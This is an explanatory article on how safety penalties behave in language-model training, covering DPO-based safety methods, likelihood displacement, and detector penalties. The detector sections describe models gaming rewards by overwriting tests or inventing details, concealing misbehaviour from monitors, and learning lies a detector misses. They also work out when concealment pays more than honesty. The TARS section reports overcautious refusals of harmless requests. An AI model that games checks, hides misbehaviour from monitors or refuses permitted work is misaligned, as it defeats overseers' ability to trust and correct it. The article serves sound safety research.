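Developers who want a chatbot to decline harmful requests, rather than forget how to answer them, often train it on pairs of answers. For each prompt, a person or another model marks one answer as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. Its loss for one pair is

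−ln σ(β × [gain of the preferred answer − gain of the dispreferred answer])

An answer's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the current model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, so the loss falls towards zero as the preferred answer's gain rises further above the other answer's. The smaller the constant β, the larger this difference must be to reach the same loss.

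The loss depends only on the difference between the two gains. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the other becomes 1,000 times less likely, the loss improves as much as if the preferred answer had become 100 times more likely and the other answer had not changed.

### How a safety penalty enters the loss

Annotators often prefer the more helpful answer, which may be the harmful one. In BSO (Bregman Safety Optimization), Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer, so C plays the part of λ. In the ideal solution, an answer's probability is proportional to

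reference probability × e^((r − Cs)/β)

where r is its helpfulness and s is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Raising C can only make unsafe answers less likely here, as the theorem for perfect training requires.

The training loss handles C differently. Each pair has a ratio R, which starts at e^(−CΔs), where Δs is the preferred answer's s minus the other's. Every update pushes the preferred answer up relative to the other, and R determines how hard. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues favour, the weight on the push is

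(R^(1+a) + R^(−a)) / 4

where a is an amplification setting (the paper calls it λ). If the two answers are equally safe, R starts at 1 and the weight at one half, the same as in DPO. If the preferred answer is safe and the other is unsafe, R starts at e^C. With C = 30 and a = 0.2, the weight then starts at about 10¹⁵.

If the preferred answer is the unsafe one, R starts at e^(−C), which is almost zero. A DPO-style loss weights the pair by R/(1 + R), so the pair has almost no effect on training. In the formula above, the second term dominates and gives a weight of about 100. Since each update favours the answer labelled as preferred, a heavier penalty would push the model harder towards the unsafe answer, unless the data also contained the same pair with the opposite label.

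Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by editing the data first. They swap the labels when the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, and drop the pair when both are unsafe. This puts the answers in the same order as an enormous C would and achieves much of its effect, so they can keep C moderate and use it only to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

### Two sweeps that may share a breaking point

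Nguyen and colleagues used the edited data to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, at eight values of C from 5 to 50. Small values barely improved harmlessness. The best balance of harmlessness and helpfulness came at C = 30, and results dropped from C = 40 upwards. They also held C at 30 and varied a from 0 to 1. Results were best at a = 0.2, and both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed at 0.6 and above. This second experiment shows the reversal more clearly, because putting more emphasis on pairs that favour a safe answer over an unsafe one made the model less safe.

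Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the safety term overwhelms the helpfulness signal. That accounts easily for a loss of helpfulness, but less easily for a loss of harmlessness. Their formula suggests another possibility. The starting weight on a safe-over-unsafe pair is about e^((1+a)C)/4, so both sweeps vary the same exponent:

| C | a | (1 + a)C | Starting weight | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
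| 5 | 0.2 | 6 | 100 | Little gain in harmlessness |
| 30 | 0.2 | 36 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | Best balance |
| 30 | 0.5 | 45 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | Usable but slightly worse |
| 40 | 0.2 | 48 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Drop |
| 30 | 0.6 | 48 | 2 × 10²⁰ | Both metrics collapse |

Both sweeps have gone wrong by an exponent of 48. In the sweep over a, the model was still usable at 45. Nguyen and colleagues tested no value of C between 30 and 40, so the onset in that sweep could be anywhere between 36 and 48. Both sweeps are therefore consistent with a shared threshold, which computer arithmetic could produce. The number formats common in training can't hold anything above about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Nguyen and colleagues clip the gradient, which requires squaring its entries to compute its length. The square of the weight is about 8 × 10³⁷ at an exponent of 45 and 3 × 10⁴⁰ at 48. If the code follows the formula directly, the length comes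 out as infinite at 48 and clipping shrinks the whole update to zero, so the model learns nothing from any batch that contains a safe-over-unsafe pair.

This is a conjecture. Other factors in the gradient also affect its length, and the sweep over C is too coarse to show that the two thresholds coincide. Logging the gradient's length during training would be an easy way to check. If the conjecture is right, the reversal is a failure of the optimiser, and rescaling the weights would remove it.

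The sweeps are weak evidence. They cover one small model, and Nguyen and colleagues mention no repeated seeds. Each run takes about 20 minutes on a single processor, so five seeds at each value of C would take less than 14 hours. Both metrics also come from an automatic scorer, applied to one answer per prompt.

### A margin that is harder to overdo

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same swapping and dropping with the ordinary DPO-style weight, which cannot exceed 1. Its safety margin, Δ, enters the loss just as C does in BSO, and Nguyen and colleagues show that SafeDPO is a special case of their method. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmless answers stayed high at every Δ from 0 to 20, but helpfulness deteriorated at Δ = 50.

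Adding the margin to ordinary DPO, trained on harmlessness preferences without the data edit, helped steadily:

| Margin (Δ) | Harmless answers | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 86.3% | 1.62 |
| 5 | 90.1% | 3.11 |
| 10 | 93.9% | 3.43 |

These margins are much smaller than the C = 40 at which BSO had problems, so the two results don't conflict. The bounded weight probably matters too, since no pair can outweigh the rest of its batch by a factor of 10¹⁵.

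A bounded weight can still harm a model if it stays at its maximum for too long. In SafeDPO, the weight falls to one half only when the safe answer's lead, multiplied by β, reaches the margin Δ. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the safe answer has to become e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times more likely relative to the unsafe one. With Δ = 50, the factor is about 10²¹⁷. Training therefore keeps suppressing the unsafe answer at full strength, much as gradient ascent does in unlearning. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why large margins degrade the model.

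They also prove that the margin does not change which model is optimal. But the optimal model gives unsafe answers a probability of exactly zero, which a language model can approach but never reach. Every real run therefore stops short of the optimum, and the margin affects where it stops.

The human evaluation of SafeDPO gives some idea of how far to trust the automatic scorer, which BSO also uses. People judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, close to the scorer's 97.2% on a larger set of prompts. But the scorer rated SafeDPO as more helpful than the model before preference training, while people found 49.9% of SafeDPO's answers helpful, compared with 86.8% of the earlier model's. The harmlessness results in both papers are therefore more trustworthy than the helpfulness results.

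### When training pushes refusals away

Preference training can also reduce refusal when the weights are well behaved and there is no explicit penalty. The loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' gains in log-probability, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability must go to a third answer. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that the third answer can be the opposite of the preferred one.

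A small invented example shows how this can happen. A language model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden state. It also has a list of numbers for each possible next word, called an output vector. To score a word, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

Suppose there are three one-word answers to a harmful request. A and B are refusals, with output vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and Y is compliance, with output vector (0, −3). The hidden state is (2, 0), so the scores are 2, 2 and 0. A developer now trains the model to prefer A to B. To keep the example simple, only the hidden state can change. The slope of the DPO loss moves it along A's vector minus B's, which is (0, −1):

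| Hidden state | A's lead over B | A | B | Y | Total refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% | 94% |
| (2, −0.25) | 0.25 | 48% | 38% | 14% | 86% |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% | 33% |

With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, so training looks successful, but total refusal falls from 94% to 33%. The two refusals share the same first coordinate, so it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. This leaves the direction that separates A from B, and Y lies far along it. If Y's vector had been (0, 3), the same training would have raised total refusal to 99.5%.

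In the middle row, A has become slightly more likely even though total refusal has already dropped by 8 points. A developer who monitored only the preferred answer would not yet see a problem.

Real models behave similarly. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". Over ten runs with different prompts, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. With less similar answers, the shift was often harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as a lower-case "yes".

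They then tried to strengthen refusal in two chatbots that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. An automatic judge identified the refusals, which counted as better than any other answer, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, refusal had fallen sharply on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal before DPO | Refusal after DPO |
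|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Training lowered the loss, as it should, but it also lowered the refusal rate, which is a different measure. Refusal fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training, so the drop was not a failure to generalise. It was not a compromise with helpfulness either, because refusal was the only goal. In effect, this is a reversal that starts at λ = 0.

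The likely cause is that the models already refused so often. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training resembled preferring "No" to "Never". When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, refusal dropped about as much as it did on the full dataset.

### Finding the harmful pairs

Longer answers need a measure of similarity that covers every word. Razin and colleagues add up the model's hidden states over the preferred answer to get a vector S⁺, and over the dispreferred answer to get S⁻. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

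S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖²

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and ‖S⁺‖² is S⁺ · S⁺. If S⁺ = (3, 1) and S⁻ = (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If S⁻ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. A higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly, which should cause more displacement.

To test this, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range, using general preference data. Preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two answers and the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict this loss. Computing the score takes only one pass through the data and no training.

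Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal fell again. More safety data therefore made the models less safe, although the extra pairs were also worse, so quantity alone was not the cause. Training on human-labeled answers from a variety of other models also avoided the problem.

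Another remedy adds a loss term that directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. This also prevented the drop, but it increased refusal less than filtering did. Meta's Llama developers use such a term in their DPO training, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

### Later work on displacement

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses it mathematically and proposes a two-level training scheme. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes it as a critical issue for such methods.

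Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe, however. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models to follow instructions and then trained them further on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety preferences. They tracked the probability of the preferred answers in one model, Gemma-2, and it fell a lot under both DPO and SafeDPO. Yet across all eight models, these two methods were among the best at making models resist harmful requests. The results may differ from Razin and colleagues' because these models had no earlier safety training, so they had fewer refusals to lose, and fewer of their training pairs probably consisted of two refusals.

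Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, adds a term that pulls the probabilities of both answers back towards the reference model. The pull has a maximum strength, so it can't dominate the training. In a sweep on Llama-3.1, raising the weight on this term steadily brought the model closer to the reference. Changing β in DPO had no such predictable effect. At β = 0.01, where DPO requires a very large lead, the quality of the model's answers collapsed, and the success rate of attacks was no longer a good measure of safety. A developer who strengthens preference training by lowering β should therefore read some of the answers before interpreting the safety score.

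### The amount and intensity of fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning on written refusals uses no dispreferred answer. It raises the probability of the refusal directly, so it can't lower the loss by making the refusal less likely. Accordingly, experiments that vary the amount of this training show better results. *SafeMERGE* (2025) fine-tuned two Llama chatbots on mathematical or medical questions and mixed in between 100 and 2,500 safety examples. Harmfulness fell at every step, for both models, both subjects and both safety benchmarks. In the largest improvement, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on one benchmark fell from 26.0 to 12.2 after medical training. Returns diminished, with the increase from 1,000 to 2,500 examples helping by only 0.4 to 3 points. Performance on the main task was about the same or slightly better with the most safety examples.

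Reinforcement learning on harmful prompts can also keep improving safety while making the model worse in other ways. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to reason about a request before answering it. Their method, TARS, rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and useful answers to harmless ones. As they raised the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, the model resisted more attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests and reasoned more briefly. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward soon stopped rising, the answers became very short, and one model refused to explain how to shoot a goal in football.

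TARS also includes a test of how intensely to fine-tune before reinforcement learning begins. In this warm-up, the model imitates a larger model's reasoning about harmful prompts. The team compared three learning rates (step sizes) and scored eight answers from each warmed-up model to every harmless training prompt:

| Learning rate | Average score | Best of eight | Safety and compliance after reinforcement learning |
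|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.893 | 0.947 | Worst trade-off |
| 0.00003 | 0.912 | 0.950 | Best trade-off |
| 0.0001, for more passes through the data | 0.849 | 0.912 | In between |

At the highest learning rate, the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests got worse. The comparison does not show that a more intense warm-up lowered attack resistance itself, so this is not strictly a reversal. The heaviest setting also used six passes through the data instead of the standard three, so the learning rate may not be the only cause.

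The team argues that a light warm-up leaves the model's answers more varied, which gives reinforcement learning more to choose from. They use the best-of-eight score as a measure of that variety. This explanation fits the comparison between the middle and highest rates, but not the one between the lowest and highest. The lowest rate had the better best-of-eight score and still ended with the worse trade-off, probably because the model had not yet learned enough from the warm-up.

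## What happens when the penalty comes from a detector the model can satisfy without behaving better?

Developers often can't list every bad answer in advance, so they run a detector during training and penalise whatever it flags. The detector may be a second language model that reads each answer, or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. The training penalty P is the rate of detections. A model can lower P by behaving better or by evading the detector, much as an image classifier can learn to resist a one-step attack without becoming robust.

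### A choice between three behaviours

Suppose misbehaviour earns a model a reward of 1 and good behaviour earns 0. The detector catches open misbehaviour with probability 0.9. Concealing the misbehaviour costs 0.3 and lowers that probability to 0.1. Each detection costs λ, so open misbehaviour earns 1 − 0.9λ on average and concealed misbehaviour earns 0.7 − 0.1λ. The most rewarding behaviour depends on λ:

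| λ | Most rewarding behaviour | Detected misbehaviour (P) | Undetected misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | Open misbehaviour | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| From 0.375 to 7 | Concealed misbehaviour | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Above 7 | Good behaviour | 0 | 0 |

The penalty falls at every stage, as the theorem for perfect training requires. Whether the table contains a reversal depends on the target metric. The model misbehaves every time until λ reaches 7, so total misbehaviour never gets worse. But if people review and correct the flagged cases, the undetected cases cause most of the harm, and these rise ninefold at λ = 0.375.

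If the detector never catches concealed misbehaviour, concealment earns 0.7 at every λ and the last row disappears. False alarms can have the same effect. If the detector flags good behaviour with probability f, good behaviour earns −fλ and becomes the best choice only above λ = 0.7/(0.1 − f). With f = 0.05, the threshold is 14. With f = 0.1, the detector flags good behaviour as often as concealed misbehaviour, so no penalty can make good behaviour the best choice.

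A better detector could remove the middle row instead. If it caught concealed misbehaviour more than 63% of the time, concealment would never be the best choice, and the model would go straight from open misbehaviour to good behaviour at about λ = 1.1. But this detection rate is hard to measure before training, because concealed misbehaviour may be very rare until a penalty makes it worthwhile.

In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) derives similar conditions for an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that a task is impossible. A larger fine increases the advantage of covert over open cheating. On impossible tasks, covert cheating earns more reward than giving up, and a fine can remove it only if the detector flags it more often than honest behaviour. In one of Hochberg's examples, the fine has to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

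The theory also predicts that a penalty may seem to work for a while. Training makes behaviours with higher reward more common, but a behaviour that starts out rare takes time to spread. In Hochberg's model, covert cheating takes twice as long to overtake open cheating if it starts at one case in a million rather than one in a thousand. In the example above, good behaviour gets a higher reward than open misbehaviour at λ = 4, so it may spread first. Concealed misbehaviour gets a higher reward still and would overtake good behaviour later, perhaps after the developer has stopped checking.

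Hochberg also expects covert cheating to persist mainly on tasks that the agent isn't confident of solving. When honest work is likely to succeed, its expected reward is high, so a penalty can restore it. With the values used in one example, covert cheating becomes the best choice once the chance that a task is impossible exceeds 8%. These results come from a simple mathematical model, but experiments with real models show some of the same patterns.

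### Hiding race from a classifier

In an early controlled test from fairness research, Elazar and Goldberg (*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, 2018) trained an encoder, a network that turns a tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used the numbers to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. A second, called the adversary, used them to predict the author's race. The encoder was trained to make the adversary fail, with λ controlling how strongly. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and words. The two groups were equally common, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

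With λ = 1, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, which suggested that the encoder had removed all information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a fresh classifier on the encoder's output, using the same architecture and data as the adversary. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the earlier training. When the encoder was trained without an adversary, a classifier recovered race 64.5% of the time, so adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. Fresh classifiers also succeeded on the training tweets, so the cause wasn't simply a failure to generalise.

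They repeated the experiment with several values of λ. The table shows how far the fresh classifier's accuracy was from 50%, in percentage points, so lower is better. The second race column is for an encoder trained on data in which race and sentiment were correlated. For gender and age, the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user.

| λ | Race | Race, correlated data | Gender | Age |
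|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adversary) | 14.5 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| 5 | Main task failed | Main task failed | 6.5 | 3.2 |

In the first race column, leakage rises from 6.0 points at λ = 1 to 10.2 at λ = 3, although the adversary's accuracy was still about 50%. This apparent reversal rests on one reported result per setting. With correlated data, leakage rises from 10.6 to 18.2 and falls back to 12.1 as λ goes from 1 to 2, so single runs probably vary by several points. Wherever the model could still learn the main task, every adversary left less leakage than training without one. Above λ = 5, training became extremely unstable and accuracy on the main task never rose above 50%.

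The gap between the adversary and the fresh classifier is much better established than the reversal, because it appeared in all four combinations of task and attribute tested. Strengthening the adversary in other ways didn't reliably close the gap. Using five adversaries at once cut race leakage to 4.8 points, or 8.6 with correlated data, but with ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the main task. Larger adversaries often helped with gender and age, but with correlated data they left more race leakage than the standard-sized adversary did.

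Later work tried to avoid the contest between encoder and adversary. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, used the same collection of tweets but reduced the influence of those from which a classifier could easily predict race. They measured the gap between the two groups in how well the model recognised positive and negative tweets. With the language model BERT, the method cut this gap from 0.267 to 0.124 and lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 76.2%. RLACE, which removes information that a simple linear classifier could use, gave a gap of 0.142 and an accuracy of 73.5%. On a second model, a related method called INLP cut the gap to 0.086, but accuracy dropped by 14 points. These figures don't show how well a new classifier could have predicted race, because fairer predictions don't prove that race has become unrecoverable.

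### Penalties for detected reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score by unintended means, such as changing the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a model cheated less when it was penalised for written reasoning that a monitor flagged, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

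In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared many such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with ten seeds per setting. They built three tasks with loopholes. In the first, the model could overwrite the tests for its code. In the second, it gave medical advice and earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote biographies and could raise its score by inventing details.

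All training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On the coding task, every run without a detector ended in reward hacking. A run counted as hacking if successful cheats outnumbered correct answers or if correct answers had almost disappeared.

A short calculation shows how the penalty strength should matter here. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3, so a successful cheat earns 3.5. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time, its errors are random, and each flag costs 3. Cheating then earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt with a probability p of success earns 0.2 + 3p, which is 1.25 if p = 35%. Changing the size of the penalty changes how likely success must be for honest work to pay better:

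| Penalty, as a multiple of the reward for passing | Honest work pays better if its chance of success is |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Above 60% |
| 1 | Above 20% |
| 2 | Any |

The experiments fit the general pattern. Light penalties did not reduce hacking, and the models kept hacking despite the penalty rather than evading the detector, as in the first row of the three-way choice. Heavier penalties did suppress hacking. But in the heaviest setting, with a penalty twice the reward and proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed and the model almost never solved a problem. Measuring only detections and successful cheats would have made the collapsed runs look like successes.

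Evasion of the internal classifier also tended to increase with the penalty's share of the reward, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.24, on a measure where lower values mean more evasion). This is evidence that pressure from the penalty encourages evasion, but the rate of hacking did not show a reversal.

### Which detectors work

A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a penalty. On a test set from the coding task, the internal classifier caught 51% of cheats and flagged 10% of other answers. A judge, the much larger language model Qwen3 235B, caught 67% and flagged 3.5%. Most runs still ended in hacking when either detector was used for a standard penalty.

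Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors by flipping correct labels at random. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real detectors of the same or higher accuracy. The 70% version catches 70% of cheats and wrongly flags 30% of other answers. That 40-point difference is almost the same as the internal classifier's 41, so the simulated detector's advantage probably comes from making its errors at random, which leaves the model no pattern to learn.

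More capable judges held up better during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were both about 85% accurate before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. In three of the Qwen3 235B runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three other judges that were never used in training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same runs, so a second detector is not necessarily an independent check.

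Developers can also filter flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. Filtering with the internal classifier kept the model from adapting to the detector, but some runs still hacked by exploiting errors the detector had made from the start. Filtering with the judge did not help. Even with the true labels, which are equivalent to a perfect detector, four of ten filtered runs ended in hacking. Those labels covered only successful cheats, so failed attempts and correct programs that also overwrote the tests stayed in the training data, and the model had no reason to avoid trying to cheat.

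In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built their detector around attempts for a similar reason. They labelled 173,561 coding sessions by Qwen3-8B according to whether the model had tried a shortcut, successful or not. The most accurate version of the detector almost always ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem (AUC 0.997). In reinforcement learning, strong penalties from the detector cut the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91% to 1–5%, and detection stayed accurate throughout. But the prompts had encouraged shortcuts, and under a neutral prompt the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 sessions. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a penalty can suppress cheating that a prompt elicits.

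A penalty can also work beyond its training tasks when the detector has access to the truth. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that raising the penalty for detected hacking consistently reduced hacking by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two other sets of coding problems. The rate fell from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other.

If a fixed detector becomes less reliable as the model changes, developers can update it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model regularly reads samples from training and writes new penalties for bad habits that the reward seems to encourage. In counselling and creative writing, training on the reward alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. Adding the changing penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. This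 comparison shows that the method as a whole helped, but not how much of the improvement came from updating the penalties.

Combining better detectors with easier tasks worked well in some of Wong and colleagues' experiments. For medical advice, they made the detectors more sensitive, replaced hard questions with easier ones, and used either filtering or a stronger judge. Hacking fell by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. For biographies, the same approach cut hacking by 86 points with a judge but by only 9 with the internal classifier. The classifier had caught 68% of invented material in a test before training, but it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

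Easier tasks reduced hacking even without a detector. On the easiest set of coding problems, 60% of runs ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest set. This agrees with the calculation above and with Hochberg's prediction, which both imply that cheating becomes less attractive as honest work becomes more likely to succeed.

### When training with a detector favours honesty

Some models become honest even when an undetected lie would earn the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama models on about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie the detector missed was worth 2, and a lie it caught was worth −1. They used the detector only to label the training data, then trained a reward model to predict the value of new answers.

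If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth 2 − 3t, which is less than the truth once t exceeds one third. A model that couldn't predict which lies would pass should therefore become honest at modest detection rates. But when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies, more than 85% of answers were deceptive after GRPO training, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. Training must have favoured the kinds of lie that the detector missed. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the answers in a sample were lies.

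The training algorithm made a large difference. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave's explanation is that a model trained with GRPO generates many answers of its own and gets a score for each, so it has far more chances to find lies that go unpunished.

Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. GRPO can include a penalty, weighted by β, for how far the model's answers drift from the starting model's. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less. This remedy needs a trustworthy starting model. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that large developers will constrain their models so tightly, because recent reasoning models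 have been trained with smaller and smaller values of β.

Wong and colleagues may have seen so much more evasion partly because they set β to 0.001, a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default. The two sets of experiments also differ in their tasks, rewards and detectors, so this comparison is only suggestive. Still, developers have a reason to vary the limit on drift along with λ, since a penalty that leads to evasion at one value of β may lead to honesty at another.

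Developers can also change the rewards for the alternatives. Hochberg shows that concealment has no advantage if all cheating goes unrewarded, for instance because the loophole has been repaired. Where repair isn't possible, developers can reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the three-way example with λ = 1, concealed misbehaviour earns 0.6, so any reward above 0.6 for an honest report would make reporting the better choice, whereas the penalty alone would have to exceed 7. Developers would need to check some of the reports, or the agent could claim the reward on tasks it could have solved. According to Hochberg, OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its expanded graders reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, but it leaves the rewards unchanged for answers that its misalignment monitors flag, because penalising them could favour concealment.

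## When does a heavier penalty keep helping?

In many sweeps, the safety metric improves as λ rises and then levels off. A heavier penalty kept helping in the sweeps of Spoor and colleagues and of TRADES. It also kept helping in Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, where the penalty held a model close to its starting point. Penalties like this one, which preserve behaviour that is already safe, provide some of the clearest examples.

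### Penalties that preserve earlier safety training

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a narrow set of bad examples, such as subtly harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried to prevent it in Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They fine-tuned on four sets of bad examples and measured the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions:

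| λ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 23.50 | 15.38 | 19.62 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 18.38 | 10.25 | 13.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.96 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the legal column rises, from 0.04% to 0.17%. The percentages fit about 2,400 answers per model, which would make this a rise from one answer to four. Each figure comes from a single run, but the overall decline is too large and consistent to be noise.

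An infinite λ would give back the original model, which was misaligned in only 0.08% of its answers. Training also starts from that model, so the optimiser only has to stay near a safe solution rather than find one. But with a heavy penalty, the model may learn very little. Kaczér and colleagues also trained the model on arithmetic in which the symbols for addition and multiplication had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this task, but with λ = 0.1 accuracy stayed at zero. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without the penalty but fell to 61.3% at λ = 1 (three seeds).

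Mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data also reduced misalignment, but this result is harder to interpret because an answer counted as misaligned only if it was reasonably coherent. A model could therefore look safer by giving more incoherent answers. With the legal data, raising the share of harmless examples from 1% to 20% cut misaligned answers from 12.4% to 0.7%, while incoherent answers rose from 14.5% to 33.4%. Under the KL penalty, incoherence fell along with misalignment, so the scoring rule can't explain the results in the table.

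A developer can also compute the KL penalty on separate safety data. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to protect its behaviour elsewhere. Simply adding these examples to the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment but made the model worse at the task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off, and results varied little between runs.

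Other penalties hold only part of the model in place. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on data that may include harmful examples. Their penalty is the squared distance between the model's current and original final hidden states on eight harmful prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and tested it on 1,000 other harmful prompts. Without the penalty, 67.8% of answers were harmful. That rate fell sharply once λ reached 10, and was 5.8% at λ = 50, 7.2% at 100 and 4.1% at 200. The rise between 50 and 100 is only 14 answers in 1,000, within sampling error, and Lu and colleagues report one result per λ. Accuracy on the customer's task fell only from 94.6% to 92.9% over the full range of λ.

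### A penalty with a backup controller

Heavier penalties can also work well in reinforcement learning when the agent always has a safe option. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) trained agents alongside a backup controller. If an agent proposes an action that is clearly riskier than the backup's choice, the backup takes over, and the learning algorithm treats the episode as ending there with a penalty of λ. After training, the agent acts without the backup.

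Their main theorem limits the risk at that point. Suppose every situation offers at least one action that does not trigger the backup. An agent that triggers it with probability p could have avoided the penalty without giving up any other reward, so its score is at least λp below the best possible. If its actual shortfall is ε, then p is at most ε/λ. Leaving aside the discounting of later events, this gives

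probability of harm without the backup ≤ probability of harm with the backup + ε/λ

With ε = 0.02, the last term is 0.2 at λ = 0.1 and 0.02 at λ = 1. As in the general bound for imperfect training, a heavier penalty tightens the limit only if ε grows more slowly than λ.

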